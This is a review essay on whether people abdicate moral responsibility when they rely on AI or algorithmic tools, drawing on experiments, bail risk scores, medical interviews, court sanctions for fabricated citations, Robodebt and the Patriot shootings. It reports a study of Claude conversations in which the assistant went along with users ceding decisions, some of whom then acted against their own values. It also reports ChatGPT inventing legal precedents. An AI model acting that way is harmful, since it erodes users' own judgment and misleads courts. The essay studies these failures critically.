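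Observers can also judge people who use AI harshly. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), observers gave a human user an average blame rating of 87 and the AI 57 even when the user had little agency, and 94 and 25 when the user had more. Nyilasy and colleagues likewise found that observers held an employee more responsible for a failure when his teammate was an AI.

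### Avoiding a difficult choice

People may also delegate a decision when all they stand to gain is relief. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 5,639 people a choice between two real donations, $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, some participants could leave the decision to another participant, and others could leave it to an AI about which the researchers told them almost nothing.

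In the first of two experiments, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to the person. In the second, which had larger and more representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. This is surprising because people generally say in surveys they don't want machines to make moral decisions. They may feel differently when they have to make the decision themselves. In the second experiment, 41% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy.

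People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and the difference was a quarter of a point larger with the AI. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring abdication. But participants chose whether to delegate, so those who felt less responsible from the start may have been more willing to delegate.

Hüholt and Szech think people persuade themselves to trust the AI. They asked all participants to rate how good AI is at moral decisions, and varied whether the donation was real or hypothetical. Among people who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so the group that rated AI highest did not start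 out with a higher opinion of it. These participants seem to have formed that opinion when it would help them justify leaving a real decision to the AI.

The effect is small, and people may also have thought harder about AI when they could use it for something real. Still, it suggests how a convenient excuse could turn into moral complacency if people come to believe it and no longer feel that they are avoiding responsibility. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI explained that it would decide better, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% said the person would decide better and 44% mentioned handing over responsibility.

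Some participants may have been right to delegate. Neither donation was clearly wrong, and Danaher would say that such a hard choice is a good candidate for a machine. But the participants could not have known that this AI was suitable, since they knew nothing about how it worked. It was a neural network that the researchers had trained to imitate participants who made the choice themselves.

### Declining to see an explanation

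People can also avoid a moral cost by keeping the decision but not finding out what the machine's advice is based on. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) had participants act as loan officers for a private American lender and allocate real $10,000 loans between pairs of unemployed borrowers. There were 2,512 participants, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). An AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could look at this prediction, and many could also see an explanation of it, which might reveal that it was partly based on the borrower's race or gender.

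*Explanations on Mute*, a paper from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a loan experiment in which about 80% of participants looked at an AI's prediction, but only about 45% of those offered an explanation chose to see it. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were keener to see the prediction. But when the researchers presented the explanation as a check on fairness, this group was about 10 percentage points more likely than the fixed-bonus group to skip it. The gap almost vanished when the researchers replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, so these participants were not just saving time.

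Learning that race and gender had raised the predicted risk could have cost participants money. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, reports that participants who learned this were 7.4 points more likely to move towards dividing the money equally, which meant lending to someone the AI expected to default. Participants who did not look could follow the prediction without knowingly discriminating. This is close to what lawyers call wilful blindness. Observers did not accept it as an excuse and imposed penalties 51% higher on people who had chosen not to find out.

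Most people who don't open an explanation are probably not trying to avoid what it might reveal. In a second experiment, Chan removed the question of fairness and asked people what they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment had caused a borrower's high-risk rating. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the rating, the rating was probably too harsh. Yet participants offered 26% less for it than before. Guiding them through the reasoning raised their offers by 24%.

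A loan officer who skips explanations might therefore be avoiding guilt, failing to see their use, or leaving the decision to the system. Checking whether she skips them mainly when they could cost her a bonus could help to tell these apart. If she does, she is protecting herself. A morally complacent officer would have no special reason to avoid explanations about race and gender, because she would not expect to be held responsible for what they revealed.

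### Small stakes and anonymous participants

A participant who cheated as much as possible on the dice gained 25 cents, and Chan's loan officers could earn a dollar. People might be more careful with larger sums, or more tempted. Köbis and colleagues point out that dishonesty in the dice task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. But the studies that found this looked at people reporting their own rolls, and it is less certain that the difference in cheating between people who set a dial and people who write rules would be as large in an office.

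Most of these experiments also used tasks designed to tempt people. But delegation may improve behaviour when a task rewards cooperation, as in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, which used a game about avoiding a shared loss. After trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants in Köbis and colleagues' dice and tax experiments said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

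Anonymous participants have no professional duties and don't have to explain later why they set the dial to "maximize profit". A loan officer has colleagues, rules and perhaps a log of every instruction she gives the software, which make it harder for her to deny what she asked for. She also uses the software every day for years, so she has far more opportunity to start believing her own excuses. Feier and colleagues' sessions lasted about 45 minutes and Engelmann and colleagues' about eight minutes, which is too short to observe such a change.

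## What judges, doctors and chatbot users do and say

An experiment may take less than an hour, but a judge may use the same risk score for years when deciding whether to jail people. Court records show how judges' decisions changed after courts began using these scores, and transcripts show how often people ask a chatbot to make choices for them. Neither source shows whether people still regard those decisions as their own. Researchers have to ask them, and professionals have good reasons to say they do.

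### Bail decisions in Kentucky

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home before trial. She can release him on a promise to return, or require bail money and keep him in jail if he can't pay. Many courts give her a risk score, an estimate of how likely he is to miss his court date or be arrested again.

Kentucky has used risk scores since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where the economist Alex Albright works. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), Albright studied about 131,000 cases there from March 2011 to June 2013. The score came from a checklist, not from AI in today's sense. A court officer added up points for factors such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear, then told a judge over the phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to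 24). The judge decided within a few minutes.

In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could overrule the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk". The law did not change how officers calculated the risk scores, so Albright could test whether a recommendation affects judges who already have the prediction it is based on.

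Albright compared defendants at low or moderate risk with those at high risk, for whom the law recommended nothing. After the law took effect, judges released about 50% more of the first group without requiring money. The law also required officers to mention the risk level, which judges had apparently used in only about 80% of cases before, and this may explain some of the rise. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low-risk, so the recommendation must have influenced judges in some other way.

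Judges still often rejected the recommendation. It covered 90% of defendants, but before the law, judges had released only 32% of all defendants without requiring money. Even a 50% rise in that share would have left them rejecting the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered. In earlier slides on the research, Albright reported that judges rejected it more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

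The effect on how many defendants were released before trial was even smaller. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released rose from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The two results can both be true because some of the defendants whom judges no longer asked for money would have paid it and been released anyway.

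### Cover for decisions that turn out badly

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. In Albright's model, a judge compares what each choice could cost her reputation:

Cost of requiring money = Pr(detention) × c(detention)

Cost of release without money = Pr(misconduct) × c(misconduct)

If a judge requires bail money and the defendant pays it and then commits a crime, she faces no blame because her caution looks justified. If she releases him without requiring money and he commits a crime, everyone can see her mistake and her reputation suffers.

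Suppose a judge is deciding whether to require money bail. If she does, there is a 50% chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, which would lose her 2 points of reputation. If she releases him without bail, there is a 10% chance that he commits a crime, which would lose her 15. On average she loses 1 point by requiring bail and 1.5 by releasing him, so she requires bail. Now suppose that the state recommends release, and she can say that she followed the recommendation. If this reduces her loss from a crime from 15 points to 8, she loses only 0.8 on average by releasing him, so she lets him go, although she thinks he is exactly as dangerous as before.

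The results in Kentucky fit this model, but Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature, whose wishes they are supposed to take seriously. The recommendation also showed how much risk the state was willing to accept, which a score alone does not. Agreeing was also slightly easier than giving a reason for disagreeing, though the reason could be very short.

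Other evidence suggests that judges do worry about blame. Albright cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after his office set low bail for someone who went on to kill. Critics objected partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. Clinicians feel a similar pressure. Albright quotes a school therapist who asked, about a patient a system has labelled high-risk, "you're just going to let them go?"

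A professional who follows a score and turns out to be wrong can share the blame with whoever designed it, but if she rejects the score and is wrong, she has to take the blame alone. This gives her a reason to follow the score even if she thinks her own judgment is just as good.

A judge who wants cover expects people to hold her responsible, so she is not morally complacent. In Kentucky, the cover may even have improved judges' decisions. A judge who jails a harmless man to protect her reputation fails to give his case proper attention, as a complacent judge does, and the state's recommendation made it safer for her to release him. But the same cover would have made it safer to jail such people if the state had recommended detention.

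A judge who uses a recommendation as cover could still become morally complacent if she comes to believe her own excuse. Albright mentions judges in New York who routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. This was true when the law left them no choice, but it would have been false in Kentucky, where a judge could reject the recommendation in two words.

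### Judges who use scores less

Judges do not always rely more on a risk score as they get used to it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied how judges sentenced defendants after they began to receive risk scores. The scores changed their sentences, but the judges systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims other than reducing risk. Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones. Over time, however, judges appeared to use the scores less.

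If familiarity steadily made judges complacent, one would expect the opposite. An earlier study by Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky also lost interest in their tool as support for it within the court system faded. Their use of it seems to have depended on the court system as well as on their own trust in the tool.

In Pennsylvania, judges barely used a sentencing tool, and the state's own analysis found that it had no effect on sentences. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) attributes the low use mainly to organisational causes, not to distrust of machines. Counties had different customs for the reports that judges receive before sentencing, officials had altered the tool after years of resistance, and judges were poorly informed about it. A judge who didn't use the tool may never have seen a score, so her not using it doesn't show how seriously she takes her decisions.

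### Conversations with a chatbot

Judges receive recommendations whether or not they want them, but chatbot users usually ask for advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week of December 2025 to find out how often AI might "disempower" people. They define this as giving people false beliefs, leading them to value judgments that are not authentically theirs, or leading them to act against their own values.

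Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For value judgments, this meant users leaving moral questions to Claude, such as whether they were good people. For actions, it meant users letting Claude make decisions that involved their values, or write the messages that carried out those decisions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The rates in the table are approximate, and the severe rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

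| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Users in the severe group for actions left many decisions to Claude, in several areas of life. This was rare, but it would happen about 17,000 times a day at 100 million daily conversations, a figure Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration. The averages also include many programming conversations, which rarely involve moral choices. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

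The severe rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. For actions, moderate cases were about 50 times as common as severe ones, so if the model had rated only 2% of them one level too high, those errors could account for the whole severe group. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed someone who asked Claude to make one decision a day for a year.

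In the more serious cases, users typically asked what to do or say and accepted the answer with little resistance. Some returned dozens of times for the next message to send to a romantic interest, with emojis and instructions on how long to wait. Anthropic describes these users as "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude as going along with it, which sounds much like abdication.

But many of these people were in trouble. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and the potential for disempowerment was higher when users were more vulnerable. Someone who is too distressed to decide and asks for help has not necessarily failed in a duty.

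Disempowerment also differs from moral complacency. A man who ends a relationship with a message that Claude wrote may accept that leaving was his decision. Another may receive advice that matches his values and still tell his partner that the AI decided. Only the second man denies responsibility for the decision, but the study would more readily classify the first as disempowered.

About 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million, showed signs that users had acted against their own values. Many had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it. The researchers used a model to summarize these conversations, with illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations. In one phrase, "I should have listened to my own intuition", the user accepts that they should have decided for themselves. In another, "you made me do stupid things", the user blames Claude. The researchers did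 not count how many people took each view.

Most users did not seem to mind handing over their judgment at the time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts and regretted it. This potential also became more common in the sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether people were relying on Claude more or different people had started to leave ratings.

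### How judges explain their use of scores

In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial release hearings in four large American criminal courts. Most hearings took about five minutes. The judges said they used risk scores selectively, often to justify a harsh decision when they were short of time or under public scrutiny.

A judge who decides a case and then cites a score that agrees with her may be using the score as an excuse, like the manager with the poor hiring tool, but she made the decision herself.

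Other cases come closer to moral complacency. When judges thought a charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with public safety, they often deferred to the score, because a mistake would do little harm to their reputations. One compared the role to calling "balls and strikes", as a baseball umpire does. The defendant has just as much to lose in these cases, since a few days in jail can get him fired. If the judge gives the case less attention only because she has less to lose, she is judging her responsibility by what could happen to her.

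Esthappan also cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with risk scores, while 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with them. Some judges therefore seem to follow scores more often than they agree with them. They may want protection from blame, or they may have reached the same decision for other reasons. Small differences in how judges understood the two questions could also explain part of the gap.

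Judges know that their profession expects them to take responsibility for their decisions. Torys' *AI will not be judging you* describes Canadian Judicial Council guidelines stating that AI cannot replace judges' exclusive responsibility for those decisions. Escott's *Access to just us?* (2025) reports that, in a survey of 115 Canadian judges, 13 believed that AI would replace judges within 30 years and another 31 thought that it might. A judge who expects to be replaced may still do her job conscientiously now.

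### How radiologists and pathologists describe their responsibility

In *KI in der bildgebenden Diagnostik verantwortet vertrauen*, Brandt, Fritz and colleagues (2025) interviewed six radiologists, two pathologists and two veterinary pathologists in Germany, all of whom had used AI in their work. All ten said they remained fully responsible for their own part of a diagnosis when AI helped them, and none thought the AI could be responsible. They insisted on being able to check its results, and one compared it to a student assistant.

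However, the doctors mostly used "responsibility" to mean legal liability. Even when the interviewer asked about moral responsibility, they found it hard to separate it from liability. A doctor can accept that a patient may sue her and still not treat the diagnosis as hers to make. Their answers are therefore good evidence of whom they expect to be held legally liable for a mistake, but weaker evidence of how they approach a scan.

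They also made exceptions. One radiologist who warned against trusting AI blindly reported no longer feeling responsible for measuring bones and angles, and did not repeat the software's measurements. This is probably sensible, because software measures faster and more precisely than people. But a wrong angle could affect the diagnosis, for which the radiologist claims full responsibility.

The same radiologist described days with 200 chest X-rays, about 180 of them normal, and wanted AI to remove at least 150 of the normal ones. Nobody would then look at those images unless the hospital arranged for someone to check a sample. Radiologists can hardly be responsible for reading X-rays they never see, so responsibility would move to whoever decided the software was good enough to sort them.

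Brandt and colleagues suggest that doctors might responsibly rely on a system without checking every result if they had tested its competence at a particular task and kept re-evaluating it. On this view, the radiologist who does not repeat the measurements has not abdicated responsibility, provided that somebody still checks from time to time that the software measures correctly.

One doctor said that if a device makes nine good suggestions and then a bad one, a doctor who relied on it could think that the device made the mistake, since it normally does so well. This is almost exactly what Khomkhunsorn describes, that reliability weakens people's sense that a result is theirs. The doctor did not report having reacted this way, only that it may happen. The interviewees thought that learning how AI fails would help, as would software that offers several possible diagnoses with probabilities,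 so that the doctor has to choose.

Ten volunteers cannot represent a profession. Eight of them had done research on AI, so they probably knew more about its weaknesses than most of their colleagues.

### Why answers and records may differ

Professionals say they are responsible, while records show that recommendations change what they do. These findings are compatible, because following a recommendation does not mean giving up responsibility. They also come from different people. Albright did not ask Kentucky's judges how responsible they felt, and Brandt and colleagues did not watch the doctors at work. Still, people might claim a decision as theirs but not treat it that way, for several reasons.

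The judges and doctors may be giving the answer they think they should. Few doctors would want to tell an interviewer that the computer makes the diagnosis, and judges have official guidelines on whose decision it is. This pressure probably affects their general answers most. It explains the details less well, since the radiologist volunteered that some measurements go unchecked, and judges admitted that concern for their own reputations influenced them.

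People may also sincerely accept responsibility and still check too little. This is easy to understand given the doctors' focus on liability, which concerns errors already made. A radiologist who is ready to answer for an error she did nothing to prevent may be negligent, but she has not disowned the decision.

Institutional pressure is the best-supported explanation for the judges' behaviour. They have a few minutes per case, and a score can protect them if something goes wrong. The physician described by Jovchevski and colleagues faces similar pressure and follows a system to avoid a reputation for overprescribing. Such people may know that the decision is theirs but find it too difficult or risky to act on that knowledge. Latsis (2020) warns that organisations may adopt AI to protect themselves from blame. If so, the people who chose the system bear more responsibility than the employee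 who follows it.

No employer told the chatbot users to consult Claude about their relationships, so this kind of pressure cannot explain their behavior. Their conversations suggest that people sometimes hand over a decision simply because it is hard and help is available. But most of these users were deciding about their own lives, while a judge or doctor who did the same would be handing over a decision she owes to someone else.

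To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study both what people do and what the same people say about it. A hospital could record how long its radiologists look at scans the software has passed, and later ask them to explain some of the cases they got wrong. Kaas's description would closely fit a radiologist who had looked at a scan for two seconds and could not see why the hospital was asking her rather than the manufacturer.

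## Cases from courts, welfare and war

Court hearings and public inquiries can show what people did and how they explained it afterwards, often under oath. Lawyers facing penalties and ministers facing disgrace have good reason to choose their words carefully, but judges and investigators can check their explanations against emails, drafts and earlier statements. Researchers who interview volunteers can rarely do this.

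### Invented precedents in New York

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the treaty that covers injuries on international flights. Mata's lawyers argued that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, and they needed earlier court decisions to support this.

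Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for a "super search engine". According to Judge Castel, Schwartz first asked it to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit, and then asked for cases. ChatGPT produced summaries and extracts of decisions that did not exist, and Schwartz put them in a brief. He could not appear in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury.

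Schwartz could easily have checked the cases, because he knew of free websites where anyone can look up a decision by its citation. One of the invented cases, *Varghese*, began as a claim over a man's death, turned into one about a passenger who lost his seat on an overbooked flight, and broke off without a conclusion. Schwartz looked for the full text and could not find it, but it is unclear from his testimony whether he did this before the brief went to the court in March 2023 or only in April.

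Two weeks after the brief, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases it cited. In April the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz prepared an affidavit with the text ChatGPT had given him, and LoDuca looked it over and signed it. Neither man admitted until late May that the cases had come from ChatGPT.

At the hearing, Schwartz said he had assumed that ChatGPT was finding *Varghese* somewhere, perhaps among unpublished decisions. "I just never thought it could be made up," he told Judge Castel. If that is true, he explained away evidence that ChatGPT was wrong, which is strong automation bias. But Castel did not believe Schwartz's claim that he had not realised until May that the cases could be fabricated. By then Schwartz had read Avianca's complaint, realised that the court could not find the cases either, and failed to find two of them himself.

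Because the court had started the sanctions proceedings on its own initiative, Castel had to find bad faith, and careless research would not have been enough. But Schwartz had known that the cases very probably did not exist and had avoided confirming it, a form of wilful blindness. LoDuca had sworn to the truth of documents without making any inquiry. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

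Moral complacency does not describe Schwartz well, although Castel wrote that the lawyers had "abandoned their responsibilities", which sounds like it. Schwartz wrote the brief, answered the challenges to it and seems to have regarded it as his work throughout. In March he was careless and trusted ChatGPT far too much, and by late April he was protecting himself.

LoDuca comes closer to moral complacency. He read the brief for style and grammar, looked up none of its cases, and forwarded Avianca's reply to Schwartz without reading it. When the court ordered him to produce the decisions, he left that to Schwartz too. He seems to have treated his signature as a formality. But he was relying on a colleague of more than 25 years, not on a machine. He also told the court that he needed more time because he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. The lie hid how little LoDuca had to do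 with the documents he signed. He would have had less reason to hide this if he had sincerely thought that the brief was none of his concern.

### Why a signature fixes responsibility

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies that its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer must first make a reasonable inquiry. People who represent themselves certify the same thing.

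The rule deals with the problem of many hands by making the signer responsible in advance. Without it, a judge who found an invented case would have to work out which of several people in an office had trusted the chatbot, and each could blame another. The signer knows he will be held responsible while he can still correct the document. In a 1989 decision, the US Supreme Court said the rule's purpose was to bring home to the signer "his personal, nondelegable responsibility". A lawyer can give the research to a junior colleague or a computer but remains answerable for whether the document is sound.

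Judges and opposing lawyers rely on a lawyer's signature as a sign that somebody has checked the citations. Otherwise, they would have to look up every citation themselves. In Mata v. Avianca, the airline's lawyers and the court both spent time searching for decisions that did not exist.

A lawyer can be penalised for a filing that someone else signed. Castel penalised Schwartz, who had signed neither the brief nor LoDuca's affidavit, because the rule also covers anyone responsible for the violation. In a later case in Alabama, a judge released two lawyers who had not worked on the motions, even though their names appeared under them, one by mistake.

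Judges also use the word "abdication" in this setting. In a New York case in 2025, a lawyer let others use his electronic filing account to submit papers he had not written or read. One still contained a line in which an AI tool offered "a revised and more coherent version of the text". According to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026), the judge recommended sanctions partly because the lawyer had abdicated duties he could not delegate, and treated the AI drafting as evidence of this. Unlike moral complacency, abdication in this sense can be established from conduct alone, regardless of what the lawyer felt.

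### Three lawyers in Alabama

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, gives an unusually full account of how lawyers explain such a failure. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing a former head of the state's prison system. In May 2025 the defence filed two routine motions, one for permission to question Johnson before trial. Johnson's lawyers noticed that five citations in the motions were wrong or invented. Three defence lawyers from the firm Butler Snow then had to explain the errors to Judge Anna Manasco.

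| | Part in the motions | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Reeves, a partner | Added the citations from ChatGPT without looking them up | He had made a serious error of judgment and was the one responsible |
| William Cranford, who drafted and signed both motions | Read Reeves's additions for grammar and typing errors | He did not usually check citations that his supervisors added |
| William Lunsford, head of the practice group | Briefly scanned one motion and did not read the other | He expected whoever added a citation to have checked it |

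Manasco found that all three had assumed either that the draft was right or that someone else would check it. So no lawyer verified the new citations before the motions reached the court, although looking up even one would have exposed the problem.

Reeves was the only one who had relied on AI. Since 2023 the firm had required written permission to use tools like ChatGPT for research, and a full check of the results by traditional methods. He admitted breaking this policy, and Manasco called his conduct "recklessness in the extreme".

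Cranford and Lunsford did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, so their conduct is not evidence that AI weakened their sense of responsibility. Their way of working predated ChatGPT. Lunsford told Manasco that over almost fifteen years, he and Reeves had got used to taking most citations from earlier briefs, where they knew the authority existed. A junior lawyer who trusted such citations was taking a small risk. The risk became much larger when Reeves began taking citations from a chatbot and nobody told the person who signed.

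Lunsford also said that in more than a decade he had never known Reeves to add a citation without validating it. Manasco was unimpressed because Lunsford had described no procedure that would have told him if Reeves had done so. Butler Snow then paid another firm to investigate, and its 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, going back to April 2023. They found no other invented citations. This supported Lunsford's confidence in Reeves, but neither he nor Manasco had that evidence at the hearing. Lunsford had seen no errors for years, so he had no reason to start checking.

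The firm pointed out that its corrected motions cited real decisions for the same legal points. Manasco refused to reduce the sanctions, calling this "a stroke of pure luck". A reduction would also have encouraged lawyers who already felt sure of the law to let a chatbot fill in the citations.

All three lawyers apologised. Cranford told the court he understood that by signing the motions he was verifying their contents, and added, "I take full responsibility for that." He knew the duty was his and did not carry it out, so he was negligent but probably not morally complacent. It is harder to say whether Lunsford was complacent. He was the lawyer principally responsible for the state's prison cases, yet he neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to, and he told the judge that this was how his team normally worked. Three hours after Manasco demanded an explanation, Lunsford asked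 to miss the hearing because he had another one in Georgia the next day. He later said that he had filed the request in haste and had not appreciated the full context.

Manasco saw the request as an attempt to leave the problem to someone else. If she was right, Lunsford is the most likely of these lawyers to have been morally complacent, but about his colleagues rather than about AI. She publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bodies that license lawyers. She did not sanction the firm, which had repeatedly warned its lawyers.

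### The number of false filings

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of such cases and had identified 2,334 worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly number fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (Legal Reader, 2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of the year, more than the 526 in all of 2025. The problem was larger in 2026 than in 2025 but seems to have passed its peak.

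An analysis that Legal Reader cites found that 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves, so the total is not a count of careless lawyers. Many of these litigants could not afford a lawyer and may not have known that a chatbot can invent a precedent. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* also includes only matters that a court or tribunal addressed in a decision, so it omits false citations that nobody noticed. The counts for recent quarters may also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

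Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI. If that is right, the courts benefit, but lawyers may not be checking more carefully, since even a lawyer who never checks will file fewer false citations as the software improves. The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. In the analysis Legal Reader describes, 53% of the errors were invented citations and 26% were false descriptions of real cases, which a lawyer can detect only by reading the decision.

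Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so nobody can calculate how often they fail to check its output. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used fixed rules, not AI, to accuse people of having been overpaid welfare. People's entitlements depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. Between 2015 and 2019, the government's software spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what each person had reported.

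Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no income. If she could not produce payslips to disprove this, the government could demand that she repay benefits. Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, often by contacting employers. The scheme left most of that work to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from several years earlier.

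In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had calculated this way. A judge who later approved a settlement put the total of such debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses, published its report on the scheme in July 2023. The report shows that senior people could see the problem without understanding any software. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Early in 2015, officials told the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation, but the version that went to the Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed.

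Morrison, who later became prime minister, said he was entitled to assume that officials had done their duty to advise him properly. The Commission found that he should have asked why the need for legislation had disappeared, and that he had allowed the Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings. Christian Porter, who took over the social services portfolio later in 2015, had concluded that the scheme was lawful from his general knowledge of how proposals reach the Cabinet. The Commission held that this was not a rational basis for confidence, because Porter did not know whether the proposal had mentioned averaging.

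Both men treated the legal question as already answered by somebody else. Porter's case shows the danger most clearly, since a minister who relies on a process without knowing what went into it gets reassurance but no information. On these findings, he was at least negligent. Whether he was also complacent in Kaas's sense depends on whether he still thought of the scheme's legality as his responsibility, which is unclear from the findings.

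Kathryn Campbell ran the Department of Human Services, which operated the scheme. She said her failure to correct the misleading proposal had been an oversight. The Commission rejected this and concluded that she had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because she knew Morrison wanted it. If that is right, her silence was deliberate, not negligent or complacent. In 2018 the Department of Social Services received draft advice from an outside law firm that cast serious doubt on averaging, and left it as a draft. That looks more like avoiding an answer than assuming someone else had one.

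None of these people deferred to a computer's judgment, but the software let the government pursue hundreds of thousands of people without an official having to decide that any one of them owed money. An official who had to sign each demand might have noticed that many made no sense. Some staff did notice, including Colleen Taylor, who worked on debt compliance. She warned her superiors that the debts were wrong, but they did not stop the scheme.

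In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) find this pattern in disasters that had little to do with computers. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold, but the organisation did not bring that knowledge together and act on it. Kroll and colleagues blame, among other things, cultures in which nobody wants to hear bad news. They recommend assuming that people in a failing system generally acted in good faith on what they knew. The Commission's findings about Campbell show that this assumption can be wrong.

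Later proceedings moved slowly. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the Royal Commission, then reversed that decision in February 2025. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. Many of the officials had retired or moved to other jobs by the time anyone ruled on their conduct.

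### The Patriot shootings

In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. These incidents are a standard example of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the results of its inquiry into the Tornado, and they complicate the example. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and so as a threat to the battery itself. The crew had about a minute to decide. They checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited what the crew could learn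 about other aircraft in the area. Their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat, not on spotting false alarms.

So the crew did check, and the check supported the machine. Their general doubts about the displays were a reason for caution, but they did not show that this object was a friendly aircraft. If it had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. It is hard to call the crew negligent. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It is not obvious that soldiers who followed their training, with a minute to decide and little other information, gave up a decision that was theirs.

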